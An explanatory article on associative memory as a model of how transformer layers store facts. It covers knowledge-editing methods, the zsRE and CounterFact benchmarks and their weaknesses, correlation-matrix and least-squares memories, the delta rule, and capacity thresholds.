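# Associative memory as a model of how language models store facts, and how it is used to edit them

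## Facts, transformer layers and what it means to edit a model after training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training adjusts its weights, often billions of numbers, until the predictions are good, and the model learns facts about the world along with grammar and style. For example, a GPT model given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown" continues with "Seattle". Something in the weights produces this answer, but no engineer entered the fact, and it isn't stored in a table where someone could look it up and correct it.

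An associative memory stores pairs of vectors. Given one, the key, it returns the other, the value. The idea dates from the early 1970s. Since about 2020, researchers have treated layers of trained language models as memories of this kind and used their algebra to rewrite single facts. They want to know where in the weights a fact is stored and whether they can change it without retraining the model.

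### From "The Space Needle" to "Seattle"

Researchers write a factual association as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). To test whether a model has the fact, they give it a prompt that names the subject and relation, and check whether it predicts the object. The format represents facts in only one direction, from subject to object, and doesn't cover arithmetic, spatial reasoning or knowing how to do something.

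*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) follows this prompt through GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words: "The", "Space", "Need", "le", "is", "in", "downtown". It turns each token into a vector and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer then adds its output to this vector.

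Each of the 48 layers makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which moves information between positions, though only forwards: the vector at "le" can take in "Space" and "Need", and the vector at "downtown" can take in whatever the network has computed at "le". The second comes from the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. With $h$ for the residual stream, $a$ for the attention output and $m$ for the MLP output, layer $l$ computes

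$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + m^{l}, \qquad m^{l} = W_{out}\,\sigma\big(W_{in}\,\gamma(h^{l-1} + a^{l})\big).$$

The second formula applies its operations from the inside out. The function $\gamma$ rescales the vector, the input matrix $W_{in}$ maps it into a different space, and the nonlinearity $\sigma$ lets positive entries through and mostly suppresses negative ones. The output matrix $W_{out}$ then maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. Some models feed the MLP layer $h^{l-1}$ alone, without the attention output, but this difference doesn't affect anything below. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final token, "downtown", to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts the scores into probabilities, and "Seattle" gets the highest one.

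The prompt does not contain the word "Seattle", so the model must get it from its weights. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) summarises the usual account, in which attention moves information about the subject and the MLP layers look up the fact. The editing methods go further and treat a single matrix, $W_{out}$, as the memory.

### Changing a fact after training

Models need correcting because some of the facts they store go out of date and others were wrong from the start. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a 2019 model that still named Theresa May as British prime minister after Boris Johnson had taken office. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) describes a question-answering model that gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia until it was edited to answer "Windhoek". *Capacity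 Allocation at the Source* (November 2026) still starts from the problem that models' knowledge is "inevitably incomplete, outdated, or erroneous".

Post-editing, which most researchers call model editing or knowledge editing, means changing what a trained model has stored without retraining it. The phrase "post-edit model" only means the model after an edit. De Cao and colleagues define the task using an input, the model's current answer, and the answer the editor wants instead. The editor looks for new weights that produce the wanted answer for that input and keep all other predictions unchanged. Nobody can check all other predictions, so researchers use a finite sample instead, and the choice of sample matters a great deal.

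Retraining a model on a corrected corpus would also update a fact, but few organisations can afford to do that for a single correction. Fine-tuning, which runs a few more steps of ordinary training on the corrected example, is much cheaper, but Mitchell and colleagues report that it overfits. The model learns the exact sentence, fails on rewordings of it, and changes its answers to unrelated questions. Mixing in the original training data protects the unrelated answers better, but it requires keeping that data, and the rewordings still fail. Another option is to cap how far the weights may move, though De Cao and colleagues object that even a tiny change in the weights can produce completely different outputs for many inputs. The line between fine-tuning and editing is loose, since editing experiments regularly use capped fine-tuning of one layer as a baseline.

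The last option leaves the weights unchanged and puts the fact in the prompt. In this method, called in-context editing, a retrieval program adds a few worked examples before the question. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) illustrates it with a made-up change, that Brazil's official language is Spanish, and a reminder of a fact that should not change, that Canada's is English. This may well be enough for someone who only wants a chatbot to name the current prime minister correctly. But the old fact is still in the weights, and the model gives the old answer again as soon as the added text is removed.

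*MeMo* (Zanzotto, Ruzzetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the appeal of editing through associative memory as control over what a model memorises, how it stores it and how it accesses it. In an edit to the Space Needle's location, the content memorised is the city, "Seattle" or "Paris". Storage concerns whether the fact occupies one layer or is spread across six. Access concerns which inputs retrieve the fact, such as the exact sentence from the edit, any mention of the Space Needle or, undesirably, any mention of a tower. An editor can write the right content into the right layer and still get the access wrong, and most of the standard measures test access.

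### What counts as a good edit

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) explains the measures with an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport in the model from basketball to baseball. The table adapts this example.

| Measure | What it tests | Example prompt | A good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | the edit takes hold on its own prompt | "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | "baseball" |
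| Generalisation | the edit carries over to paraphrases | "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" | "baseball" |
| Specificity | other subjects stay as they were | "What sport does Kobe Bryant play?" | "basketball" |
| Fluency | the model still writes readable text | "Michael Jordan is incredible at" | sentences, not "baseball baseball baseball" |

The names vary between papers, and the same name can have different meanings. Mitchell and colleagues call efficacy "reliability", generalisation "generality" and specificity "locality". De Cao and colleagues use "generality" to mean that a method works on models that were not prepared for editing, and their "reliability" includes leaving other facts unchanged.

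There is a trade-off between generalisation and specificity. If an edit makes the model answer "baseball" to every question about sport, it will pass every paraphrase test but also give the wrong sport for Kobe Bryant. An edit that works only for its exact wording will never change the answer about Bryant, but it will fail the paraphrase tests. Meng and colleagues therefore combine efficacy, generalisation and specificity with a harmonic mean, which drops sharply when any one score is low. In their main test, plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL scored 100 for efficacy, 87.9 for generalisation and 40.4 for specificity. The harmonic mean of these scores is 65, compared with an ordinary average of 76.

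The fluency score is the entropy of the two-word and three-word sequences in text the model writes freely, with the three-word sequences counting double. Repetitive text has low entropy and lowers the score, but smooth nonsense would not. A separate consistency score compares the generated text with Wikipedia articles about things that really have the property the edit introduced.

### The two standard tests

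The older test, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), was originally designed for extracting facts from text by asking questions about it. For *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) paid crowd workers to write question templates such as "Where did x graduate from?", and collected 1,192 templates for 120 relations from the public database Wikidata. The model read a sentence and had to find the answer in it or report that there was none. De Cao and colleagues adapted the questions for editing, where the model must answer from its weights. The paraphrases were produced by translating questions into another language and back (back-translation), and can sound unnatural. One record, about a Swiss tank, pairs "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" with "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?" Each record also includes an unrelated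 question to test specificity, which in this case is about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike.

Meng and colleagues built the second test, CounterFact, because they thought zsRE was too easy. It contains 21,919 records, each specifying an edit that would make the model state something false. The appendix to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) prints one record in full, which moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Two paraphrases test generalisation. Ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, in this case other organisations with headquarters in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, test specificity. The record also includes openings for free text, such as "Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by", which a thoroughly edited model should continue with details that fit Scotland.

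CounterFact tests edits with false facts because a model may already have partly learned the true ones. Unedited GPT-2 XL answered 22.2% of the zsRE edit questions correctly, and a small change may be enough for it to get some of the others right. A false target usually starts with a low probability, so if the model favors it after the edit, the change can be attributed to the edit. However, in 22.2% of CounterFact cases (the same figure by coincidence), unedited GPT-2 XL already gave the false object a higher probability than the true one. CounterFact's success criterion is also more lenient, because the new object only has to become more probable than the old one, whereas in zsRE the new answer has to be the model's top prediction.

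The zsRE specificity score can miss the damage an edit does. When Meng and colleagues ran seven editors on GPT-2 XL, all of them scored between 23.2 and 24.9, against 24.2 for the unedited model. Fine-tuning lost only one point on that test, but it lowered the specificity score on CounterFact from 78.1 to 40.4. The unrelated question in zsRE is drawn at random from a very wide range of facts, so an edit to a fact about a Swiss tank is unlikely to affect the answer to a question about an Australian strike. The damage falls on similar subjects, whose internal vectors lie close to that of the edited subject, and CounterFact tests subjects of this kind.

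Besides random sampling, the dataset's expected answers are also a problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked 2,000 zsRE specificity questions against the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Only about 33% of the model's answers agreed with the dataset's. Even among those, the model almost never produced the exact expected string (0.5%), since a right answer can be phrased in many ways. A specificity score that starts this low has little room to fall after an edit.

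Liu and colleagues then made 2,000 edits at once and varied the strength of the penalty that protects other facts, from 150 to 1.5 million. The two usual specificity scores stayed within about five points, and the edited models scored slightly above the unedited one. But the share of questions on which the edited model kept the same most likely next token fell from 82.6% under the strongest penalty to 29.4% under the weakest. A different first token can be a harmless rewording, so 29.4% is not the share of facts that survived, but the usual scores still missed a large change. The same problem appeared on CounterFact, where the comparison score fell from 89.3 to 87.1 while agreement on the most likely token dropped to 74.1%, because the score registers only drift towards the one new object. Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with the unedited one instead of with an answer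 key, which is close to the definitions used in 2021.

### Notation

The memory is always the matrix $W$, which in an edited transformer is the output matrix $W_{out}$ of an MLP layer. A key $k$ is an input vector to $W$, produced by the layer's nonlinearity at some token. A value $v$ is the output vector, which is added to the residual stream. When the memory works, $Wk_i \approx v_i$ for every stored pair $i$. These keys and values are unrelated to the keys and values in attention.

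If the stored keys are the columns of a matrix $K$, the key covariance is $C = KK^T$, which describes which directions the keys occupy and how heavily. Its fuller name is "uncentred covariance", because the mean is not subtracted first. No one has a list of the keys that a trained layer stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$, up to a constant factor, by running Wikipedia text through the model and collecting the vectors that reach $W$.

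Other papers use different notation. Zanzotto and colleagues call the memory $C$ and write it transposed, as a sum of terms $k_i v_i^T$ with recall by $k^T C$, so their $C$ is $W^T$ in the notation used here, not a covariance. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, keep $W$ for the memory but write the key as $v_i$ and the target as $u_i$. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* writes the value as $m_i$.

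## How a correlation matrix memory stores and recalls pairs

The German engineer Karl Steinbuch invented an early associative memory, the Lernmatrix ("learning matrix"), around 1960. It is a grid in which the wires in one direction carry the features of an input, such as the dark and light spots of a printed letter, and the wires in the other direction carry its meaning. When a feature and a meaning are active together during training, the connection where their wires cross grows stronger. A machine from 1969 survives in Karlsruhe. According to ZKM's *Lernmatrix*, a museum description, its photocells read five vowels in upper and lower case, and a matrix of two hundred relays learns to recognise them.

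Steinbuch published the idea in German in 1961, and it was slow to reach readers elsewhere. Widrow, Hartenstein and Hecht-Nielsen (2005) recall in their obituary of him, *1917 Karl Steinbuch 2005*, that Bernard Widrow heard of it early and invited Steinbuch to Stanford in 1964 to compare the Lernmatrix with Widrow's network, ADALINE. Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published ADALINE's learning rule in 1960. It is now called the delta rule and is one of the three ways of writing to a matrix memory described here.

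Two researchers independently published the modern form of the memory in 1972. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, replaced the switches of the Lernmatrix with numbers. Each element of his matrix is a sum of products of one key component and one value component. Anderson (1972), in *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, modeled one group of neurons projecting to another. He found that the response to a stored input stands out most from the interference of everything else in storage when each connection is changed in proportion to the product of the activity on its two sides. This is a precise version of a rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb had stated informally in 1949, and it produces the same matrix as Kohonen's.

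### The outer-product sum and its crosstalk

The outer product $vk^T$ of a value and a key is a matrix. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th component of $v$ times the $b$-th component of $k$. A correlation matrix memory is the sum of these matrices over all $n$ stored pairs:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^T.$$

Multiplying by one of the stored keys gives

$$W k_j = \sum_{i} v_i\,(k_i^T k_j) = |k_j|^2\, v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i^T k_j)\, v_i.$$

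The first term is the wanted value, scaled by the squared length of its key. The second is the crosstalk, a sum of all the other values, each weighted by $k_i^T k_j$, the overlap between its key and the query key. When the keys have length one, this overlap is the cosine of the angle between them.

If the keys are orthonormal, meaning that they have length one and are at right angles to each other, every overlap in the crosstalk is zero and recall is exact. A space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ such keys. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the same limit, stating that a matrix with $N$ columns can hold up to $N$ pairs without error. The paper applies this old algebra to a layer of a trained image generator.

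Two keys in the plane are enough to show what goes wrong otherwise. Take $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, both of length one, with an overlap of 0.6. Their values are $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 1)$. The two outer products add up to

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The query $k_1$ returns $(1, 0.6)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The extra 0.6 comes from the second value, scaled by the overlap between the two keys. This crosstalk doesn't always cause a wrong answer. Here, a program that picks the stored value closer to the result still gets $(1, 0)$.

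Each pair is spread over the whole matrix, so losing some elements makes all pairs a little less accurate without erasing any one of them. Kohonen simulated this with 140-pixel patterns, each serving as both key and value. He made only 4,000 of the 19,600 possible connections, at random, and stored two patterns in the same connections. Part of a pattern was enough to recall most of the rest, with some gaps where connections were missing. He also calculated that for one stored pattern whose key components are all 1 or −1, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 matrix elements for each component of the value, however long the key is.

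### Least squares takes the overlaps out

Bau and colleagues credit Kohonen with the next step too, which is to stop adding up outer products and look for the matrix with the smallest total error,

$$\min_W \sum_i |v_i - W k_i|^2.$$

With the keys as the columns of $K$ and the values as the columns of $V$, the solution must satisfy the normal equation $W K K^T = V K^T$. Here $V K^T$ is just the correlation matrix memory written in one piece, and $K K^T$ is the key covariance $C$. When $C$ has an inverse, the least-squares memory is therefore

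$$W = (V K^T)\, C^{-1},$$

the old memory with the key covariance divided out. The general form, which also covers the case where $C$ has no inverse, is $W = V K^+$, where $K^+$ is the pseudo-inverse of $K$. For the two keys in the plane it gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.75 \\ 0 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

which returns $(1, 0)$ for $k_1$ and $(0, 1)$ for $k_2$, both exact.

The rows of $K^+$, $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$, are corrected versions of $k_1$ and $k_2$. Each row has an overlap of 1 with the key it corrects and 0 with the other key, so the pseudo-inverse decorrelates the keys. The least-squares memory is still a sum of outer products, but it pairs each value with its corrected key.

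The correction makes recall more sensitive to errors in the query. The corrected keys have length 1.25, so an error in the query can change the strength of either value by up to 1.25 times the error's length. Both strengths can be off at once, and the recalled vector can then be off by up to 1.58 times the error's length. For two keys of length one with cosine $c$, the corrected keys have length $1/\sqrt{1 - c^2}$, which is already 3.2 at a cosine of 0.95. Each corrected key also depends on all the other keys, so storing another pair generally changes the existing corrected keys.

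Recall is exact for any choice of values as long as the keys are linearly independent, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. A $d$-dimensional space holds at most $d$ independent keys, and $d$ such keys with their values determine the matrix completely. A third key in the plane, $k_3 = (0, 1)$, equals $1.25\,k_2 - 0.75\,k_1$, so any matrix that recalls the first two pairs correctly must return $1.25\,v_2 - 0.75\,v_1 = (-0.75, 1.25)$ for $k_3$. If the desired value is $(1, 0)$ instead, no matrix can recall all three pairs exactly, and least squares spreads the error across them. The resulting matrix returns $(0.58, 0.30)$ for $k_1$, $(0.70, 0.50)$ for $k_2$ and $(0.44, 0.40)$ for $k_3$. The result for $k_2$ is now closer to $(1, 0)$ than to its correct value $(0, 1)$, so picking the closest value gives the wrong answer.

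### The delta rule overwrites

Least squares needs all pairs at once. The delta rule writes them one at a time, like the outer-product sum, but looks at what the memory already returns for the key before it writes:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + b\,(v - Wk)\,k^T.$$

The term in brackets is the error, the difference between the wanted value and the current one. The number $b$ sets the strength of the write. For a key of length one and $b = 1$, the new matrix returns $Wk + (v - Wk) = v$, so the new value replaces the old one exactly. A smaller $b$ moves the result only part of the way from $Wk$ to $v$.

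The outer-product sum and the delta rule give different results when a fact changes. If the memory holds "Seattle" under the key for the Space Needle's location and someone writes "Paris" under the same key, the outer-product sum adds the new value to the old one, so recall returns Seattle plus Paris. The delta rule subtracts the old value, so recall returns only Paris.

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows that attention without its softmax step, which turns overlaps into weights that sum to one, is a correlation matrix memory. For a query $q$, it computes $V(K^T q)$, which equals $(V K^T)\,q$, and each token adds one pair made of its attention key and value. Once a text has more tokens than the key space has dimensions, the keys can no longer all be orthogonal, and a memory that can only add pairs has no way to make room.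 The paper therefore uses the delta rule, splitting each update into a "write" term and a "remove" term, and the network sets the update's strength $b$ between 0 and 1 for each token.

Overwriting the value for one key still changes recall for the others. If the example starts from an empty matrix and stores $(k_1, v_1)$ first, the memory already returns $(0.6, 0)$ for $k_2$. The error is $(-0.6, 1)$. Correcting it makes recall for $k_2$ exact but changes recall for $k_1$ from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.64, 0.6)$.

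| Rule | Matrix, row by row | Recall for $k_1$, wanted (1, 0) | Recall for $k_2$, wanted (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer-product sum | (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) |
| Least squares | (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Delta rule, each pair once | (0.64, −0.48), (0.6, 0.8) | (0.64, 0.6) | (0, 1) |

Correcting the first pair again disturbs the second, but less than before. Each correction leaves an error on the other key 0.6 times as large as the one it removed. A full round of both keys therefore shrinks the error to 36% of its previous size, and with further rounds the matrix approaches the least-squares solution. A single write, with no further rounds to correct it, changes recall for any other key $k_j$ by $b\,(k^T k_j)(v - Wk)$, so the change is proportional to that key's overlap with the edited one. The editing methods for language models reduce this interference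 by writing along a direction other than $k$.

### Adding, deleting and attributing single pairs

Each pair is a separate term in the outer-product sum, so adding a pair means adding its outer product, and deleting it means subtracting that same matrix. Deleting the second pair from the two-key memory leaves $v_1 k_1^T$, which returns exactly $(1, 0)$ for $k_1$ because the second pair no longer contributes crosstalk.

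Deletion requires a record of the exact key and value, because nobody can read them off the finished matrix. A deleted key can still return a value. In the example, $k_2$ now returns $(0.6, 0)$, which is $v_1$ at reduced strength, so a program that picks the closest stored value would answer with $v_1$. In a least-squares memory, subtracting $v_2 k_2^T$ also changes recall for $k_1$ from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -0.6)$, because the matrix contains $v_2$ paired with the corrected key rather than with $k_2$.

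The sum also shows how much each stored pair contributes to a result. For any query $q$, the recalled vector is $\sum_i (k_i^T q)\,v_i$, so each value $v_i$ is weighted by the overlap between its key and the query. In the example, $(1, 0.6)$ is the sum of $v_1$ with weight 1 and $v_2$ with weight 0.6.

With thousands of pairs, the shares become hard to use. In *TANSAR*, Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) analyse the memory inside a retrieval system of the same name. They measure how clearly one pair stands out by dividing the largest share by the sum of all shares. This gives 0.625 in the two-key example. With 10,000 pairs and an average cosine of only 0.04, it falls to about 1/401, even when the query is exactly a stored key, because thousands of tiny overlaps together outweigh the one real match. They therefore first select a small set of candidate pairs and calculate the shares within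 it.

### When related facts have related keys

Classical analyses of the memory assumed random keys, which are nearly orthogonal in a space of many dimensions. Anderson showed in 1972 that, for such keys, if each output neuron has $M$ inputs and the network holds $K$ pairs, the noise in a recalled value has $K/M$ times the energy (squared length) of the value. Keys computed from text don't fit this assumption, because sentences about similar things tend to get similar vectors. Abdulla and colleagues replace the assumption with quantities that can be measured on any set of keys.

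The crosstalk at key $k_m$ is $e_m = \sum_{i \neq m} g_{mi}\,v_i$, where $g_{mi}$ is the cosine between two keys of length one. Its squared length contains a term $g_{mi}^2$ for each other pair, plus mixed terms $g_{mi}\,g_{ml}\,v_i^T v_l$. If the values are random vectors of length one, independent of each other and of the keys, the mixed terms average out to zero. Averaged over all stored keys, this leaves

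$$\text{mean squared crosstalk} = (n - 1) \times \text{mean squared key cosine}.$$

Random keys in $d$ dimensions have a mean squared cosine of $1/d$, which again gives Anderson's ratio. Doubling the typical cosine from 0.03 to 0.06 quadruples the crosstalk energy.

A better choice of keys can reduce the crosstalk, but only down to a limit. The argument uses the $n \times n$ table of cosines between all keys. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$, and because the keys live in $d$ dimensions, at most $d$ of the eigenvalues differ from zero. The sum of their squares is then at least $n^2/d$, the value it takes when they are all equal. That sum is also the sum of all squared cosines in the table. Subtracting the $n$ ones on the diagonal and dividing by $n$ gives an average of at least $n/d - 1$ per key. To keep the mean squared crosstalk at or below $\varepsilon^2$,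 the number of pairs must therefore satisfy

$$n \leq d\,(1 + \varepsilon^2).$$

Abdulla and colleagues state this limit for orthonormal values, and their formula for the mean crosstalk extends it, on average, to random values. The limit does not hold for every set of values. For example, if each value were the same linear function of its key, one matrix could recall any number of pairs exactly. The limit also applies only to the size of the crosstalk, not to how many pairs a program can still tell apart.

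The same paper also reports simulations with 1,024 dimensions. Its "semantic" keys were built from random vectors rather than taken from real text. All of them share a weak common component, and each also has one of 64 stronger topic components. A third set of keys had the common component removed by subtracting the mean of all keys (centring). The table gives the mean squared crosstalk, with the wanted value at 1, and the number of pairs the memory can hold with each kind of key while the crosstalk stays below 0.25 ($\varepsilon = 0.5$).

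| Keys | 256 pairs | 1,024 pairs | 4,096 pairs | Pairs with crosstalk below 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 257 |
| Semantic | 1.13 | 4.20 | 17.30 | 58 |
| Semantic, centred | 0.63 | 2.57 | 10.17 | 101 |

Semantic keys produce 4.2 to 4.5 times as much crosstalk energy as random keys. In theory, the best possible arrangement of keys would allow 1,280 pairs at this tolerance, and even random keys allow only a fifth of that.

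With 4,096 semantic pairs, the crosstalk is about four times as long as the correct value, but the stored value that best matched the recalled vector was still the correct one in 99.5% of cases. This top-1 recall was at least 98% in every configuration that Abdulla and colleagues tried, up to four times as many pairs as dimensions. Recall stays high because the crosstalk points in no particular direction. The correct value scores about 1 against the recalled vector. If the values also have 1,024 components, crosstalk of length 4.2 adds only about $4.2/\sqrt{1024} \approx 0.13$ to the score of a typical wrong value.

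This result may be too favourable for facts in a language model. The simulated values were random or orthonormal, whereas the vectors for "Seattle" and "Portland" probably resemble each other, and similar values are easier to confuse. A transformer layer also adds the whole recalled vector to the residual stream instead of picking the closest value, so later layers receive the crosstalk too.

When keys are correlated, deleting a pair by subtracting $v_m k_m^T$ also changes recall for a neighbouring key $k_j$, by $-(k_j^T k_m)\,v_m$. For values of length one, the size of this change equals the cosine between the two keys. Abdulla and colleagues made 50 deletions from a memory of 1,024 pairs with semantic keys and 50 from one with random keys. Recall for the median neighbour changed by 1.8% with semantic keys and 1.5% with random keys. For the most similar neighbour, the average change was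 16.1% and 7.6%, respectively, but no neighbour lost its correct answer.

These percentages are smaller than the overlaps between keys because crosstalk had already lengthened the recalled vectors. The most similar semantic neighbour had an average cosine of 0.38 with the deleted key, so its recalled vector moved by 0.38. That is about 16% of the vector's length, which crosstalk had increased to more than twice that of a clean value. The same deletion would cause a larger relative change in a memory with less crosstalk. With centring, the closest neighbour in the simulation moved by 18.4%, although its cosine was slightly lower, at 0.35.

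Abdulla and colleagues also prove that deleting a pair can never invalidate a remaining pair that has passed their worst-case test for correct recall. This guarantee covered every pair when the values were orthonormal but none when they were random, even though nearly all the pairs with random values were recalled correctly.

### Why paraphrases need overlap

Orthogonal keys work best when the query matches a stored key exactly, but users rarely repeat the exact wording of a stored fact. Suppose a memory stores the location of the Space Needle under the key of one sentence, and a new wording produces a query $q$ with a cosine of 0.8 to that key. The memory returns Seattle at strength 0.8, plus crosstalk. If every new wording produced a query unrelated to the stored key, the overlap would be close to zero and the memory would return only crosstalk. Abdulla and colleagues therefore call key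 correlation the source of both generalisation to paraphrases and crosstalk.

The 1972 papers describe the same effect. Kohonen's partial patterns worked as keys because they still overlapped strongly with the complete ones. Anderson calculated how close an input must be to a stored one for the network to recognise it. The length of the recalled vector is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. Comparing that vector with the new input multiplies by the cosine again, so the recognition signal is proportional to the cosine squared and falls to half at 45 degrees. In high dimensions, this range still excludes almost all random inputs, because most directions are nearly perpendicular to each other. By Anderson's formula, the chance that a random input falls within 45 degrees of a given stored one is $(1/2)^{N/2}$ for $N$ neurons, or about one in $10^{15}$ for 100 neurons.

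However, a sentence about a different fact can overlap with a stored key as much as a paraphrase does, because sentences are not random inputs. For example, Zanzotto and colleagues built a small language model from a single correlation matrix memory. It stores four-word sequences as keys and the next word as the value, and each word that matches in the same position adds a quarter to the overlap. After storing "in the mathematics and" with the next word "physics", it also returns "physics" for "in the mathematics or", at strength 0.75. By the same arithmetic, it returns "physics" at strength 0.75 for "in the history and".

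## How many facts a matrix or an MLP layer can hold

The capacity of a memory depends on what counts as recall. If the matrix has to return every value exactly, a $d \times d$ memory holds only about $d$ arbitrary pairs. A language model is less demanding. It scores each token by comparing its final vector with a vector for that token, and only the highest score counts, so a recalled vector can be full of crosstalk and still lead to the right answer. By this standard, called top-1 retrieval, the memory works if

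$$v_i^T W k_i > v_j^T W k_i \quad \text{for every key } k_i \text{ and every other value } v_j.$$

The limit then rises from about $d$ pairs to about $d^2/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of pairs.

Exact recall can even give the wrong answer here. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two values that point the same way, $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (2, 0)$. If the memory returns exactly $v_1$, the scores are 1 for $v_1$ and 2 for $v_2$, so the model picks $v_2$. If it returns $(-1, 0)$ instead, the scores are −1 and −2, so the model picks $v_1$.

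### Where the logarithm comes from

Suppose that all keys and values are random vectors of length close to one, and that $W$ is the plain outer-product sum. For the key $k_i$, the right value scores about 1. A rival value $v_j$ scores

$$v_j^T W k_i = \sum_{l} (v_j^T v_l)(k_l^T k_i).$$

Almost every term is the product of two overlaps between unrelated vectors. Each overlap is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so the product is about $1/d$, with a random sign. The sum of $n$ such terms has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/d$.

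A typical rival is therefore harmless, but the right value has to beat all of them. The largest of $n$ independent Gaussian numbers lies about $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean, so the strongest rival scores about $\sqrt{2 n \ln n}/d$. This has to stay below 1, which gives

$$d^2 > 2\,n \ln n.$$

Barnfield and colleagues proved that this rough estimate is the exact threshold when $d$ and $n$ are large. If $d^2/(n \ln n)$ stays above 2, some matrix almost certainly retrieves every pair, and if it stays below 2, almost certainly no matrix does, even one designed with all the keys and values known in advance. To retrieve every pair, $W$ must have a positive inner product with every matrix $(v_i - v_j)k_i^T$ where $j \neq i$. Below the threshold, some sum of these matrices with positive weights is zero, so the same weighted sum of inner products would have to be both positive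 and zero.

The plain sum doesn't reach this threshold, because crosstalk also changes the right value's score. For the worst-affected of $n$ keys, crosstalk lowers that score by about $\sqrt{2 n \ln n}/d$ and raises the highest wrong score by the same amount. These two changes must add up to less than 1, which requires $d^2 > 8\,n \ln n$. Barnfield and colleagues prove that the plain sum retrieves every pair when the constant is above 8, and they state that 8 is the best possible constant for it.

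For $d = 4{,}096$, the width of the residual stream in Llama-3-8B, the threshold is about 630,000 pairs, and the guarantee for the plain sum covers about 174,000. Exact recall is limited to 4,096 pairs. At the threshold, the matrix has about 27 entries for each pair.

Between 174,000 and 630,000 pairs, the plain sum of outer products still gives the right value for most keys, and Barnfield and colleagues use this in their proof. They reserve a small share of the dimensions and store all pairs as outer products in the rest. They then find the keys whose right value scores below another value or only slightly above it, and store only those pairs again in the reserved dimensions, with just enough weight to fix them.

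### What the threshold assumes

The theorem assumes that every key and value is drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution, which real facts don't follow. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, point out that the threshold stays the same when keys are longer in some directions than in others, as long as they remain Gaussian and fill the whole space. The best matrix can undo this stretching, although the plain sum doesn't. The argument doesn't cover keys that cluster by topic, or a paraphrase with a slightly different key.

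The theorem also assumes that each key has its own value, but many athletes share the answer "basketball". Facts probably violate this assumption more often than any of the others. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, warn that the capacity of a linear memory can fall back to about $d$ when keys share values.

The finite size of real matrices works in the other direction. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that the threshold for moderate sizes is closer to

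$$d^2 = n\,(2 \ln n - 3 \ln \ln n).$$

They trained matrices of seven sizes and found the point at which retrieval failed. The fitted coefficient of the correction was −2.97, compared with a predicted −3. With the correction, the limit at $d = 4{,}096$ would be about 860,000 pairs instead of 630,000, although the formula leaves out smaller terms that nobody has worked out. The correction shrinks so slowly as $d$ grows that the asymptotic figure is only a rough guide at any practical size.

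A memory in the middle of a network may not need to rank the right value first, since later layers can still choose among the candidates. Barnfield and colleagues therefore also analyse a weaker goal, in which the right value only has to rank within a fixed top fraction. Capacity then grows in proportion to $d^2$, without the logarithm. By their formula, a matrix with $d = 4{,}096$ could keep the right value in the top 1% for nearly all of about 2.1 million keys. But 1% of 2.1 million is 21,000, so later layers would still have to choose among that many candidates.

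Linear attention stores its memory in a matrix with $S$ entries, so it provides a rough check of the logarithm in trained networks. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026), models trained for recall retrieved about $S/32$ pairs with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and $S/36$ with 32,768. If the whole vocabulary is the set of rivals, the heuristic predicts $2 \ln 8{,}192 \approx 18$ and $2 \ln 32{,}768 \approx 21$ entries per pair. The trained models needed about three quarters more entries per pair than predicted, but the number they needed rose by 12.5% with the larger vocabulary, close to the predicted 15%. Accuracy declined smoothly as the number of pairs grew.

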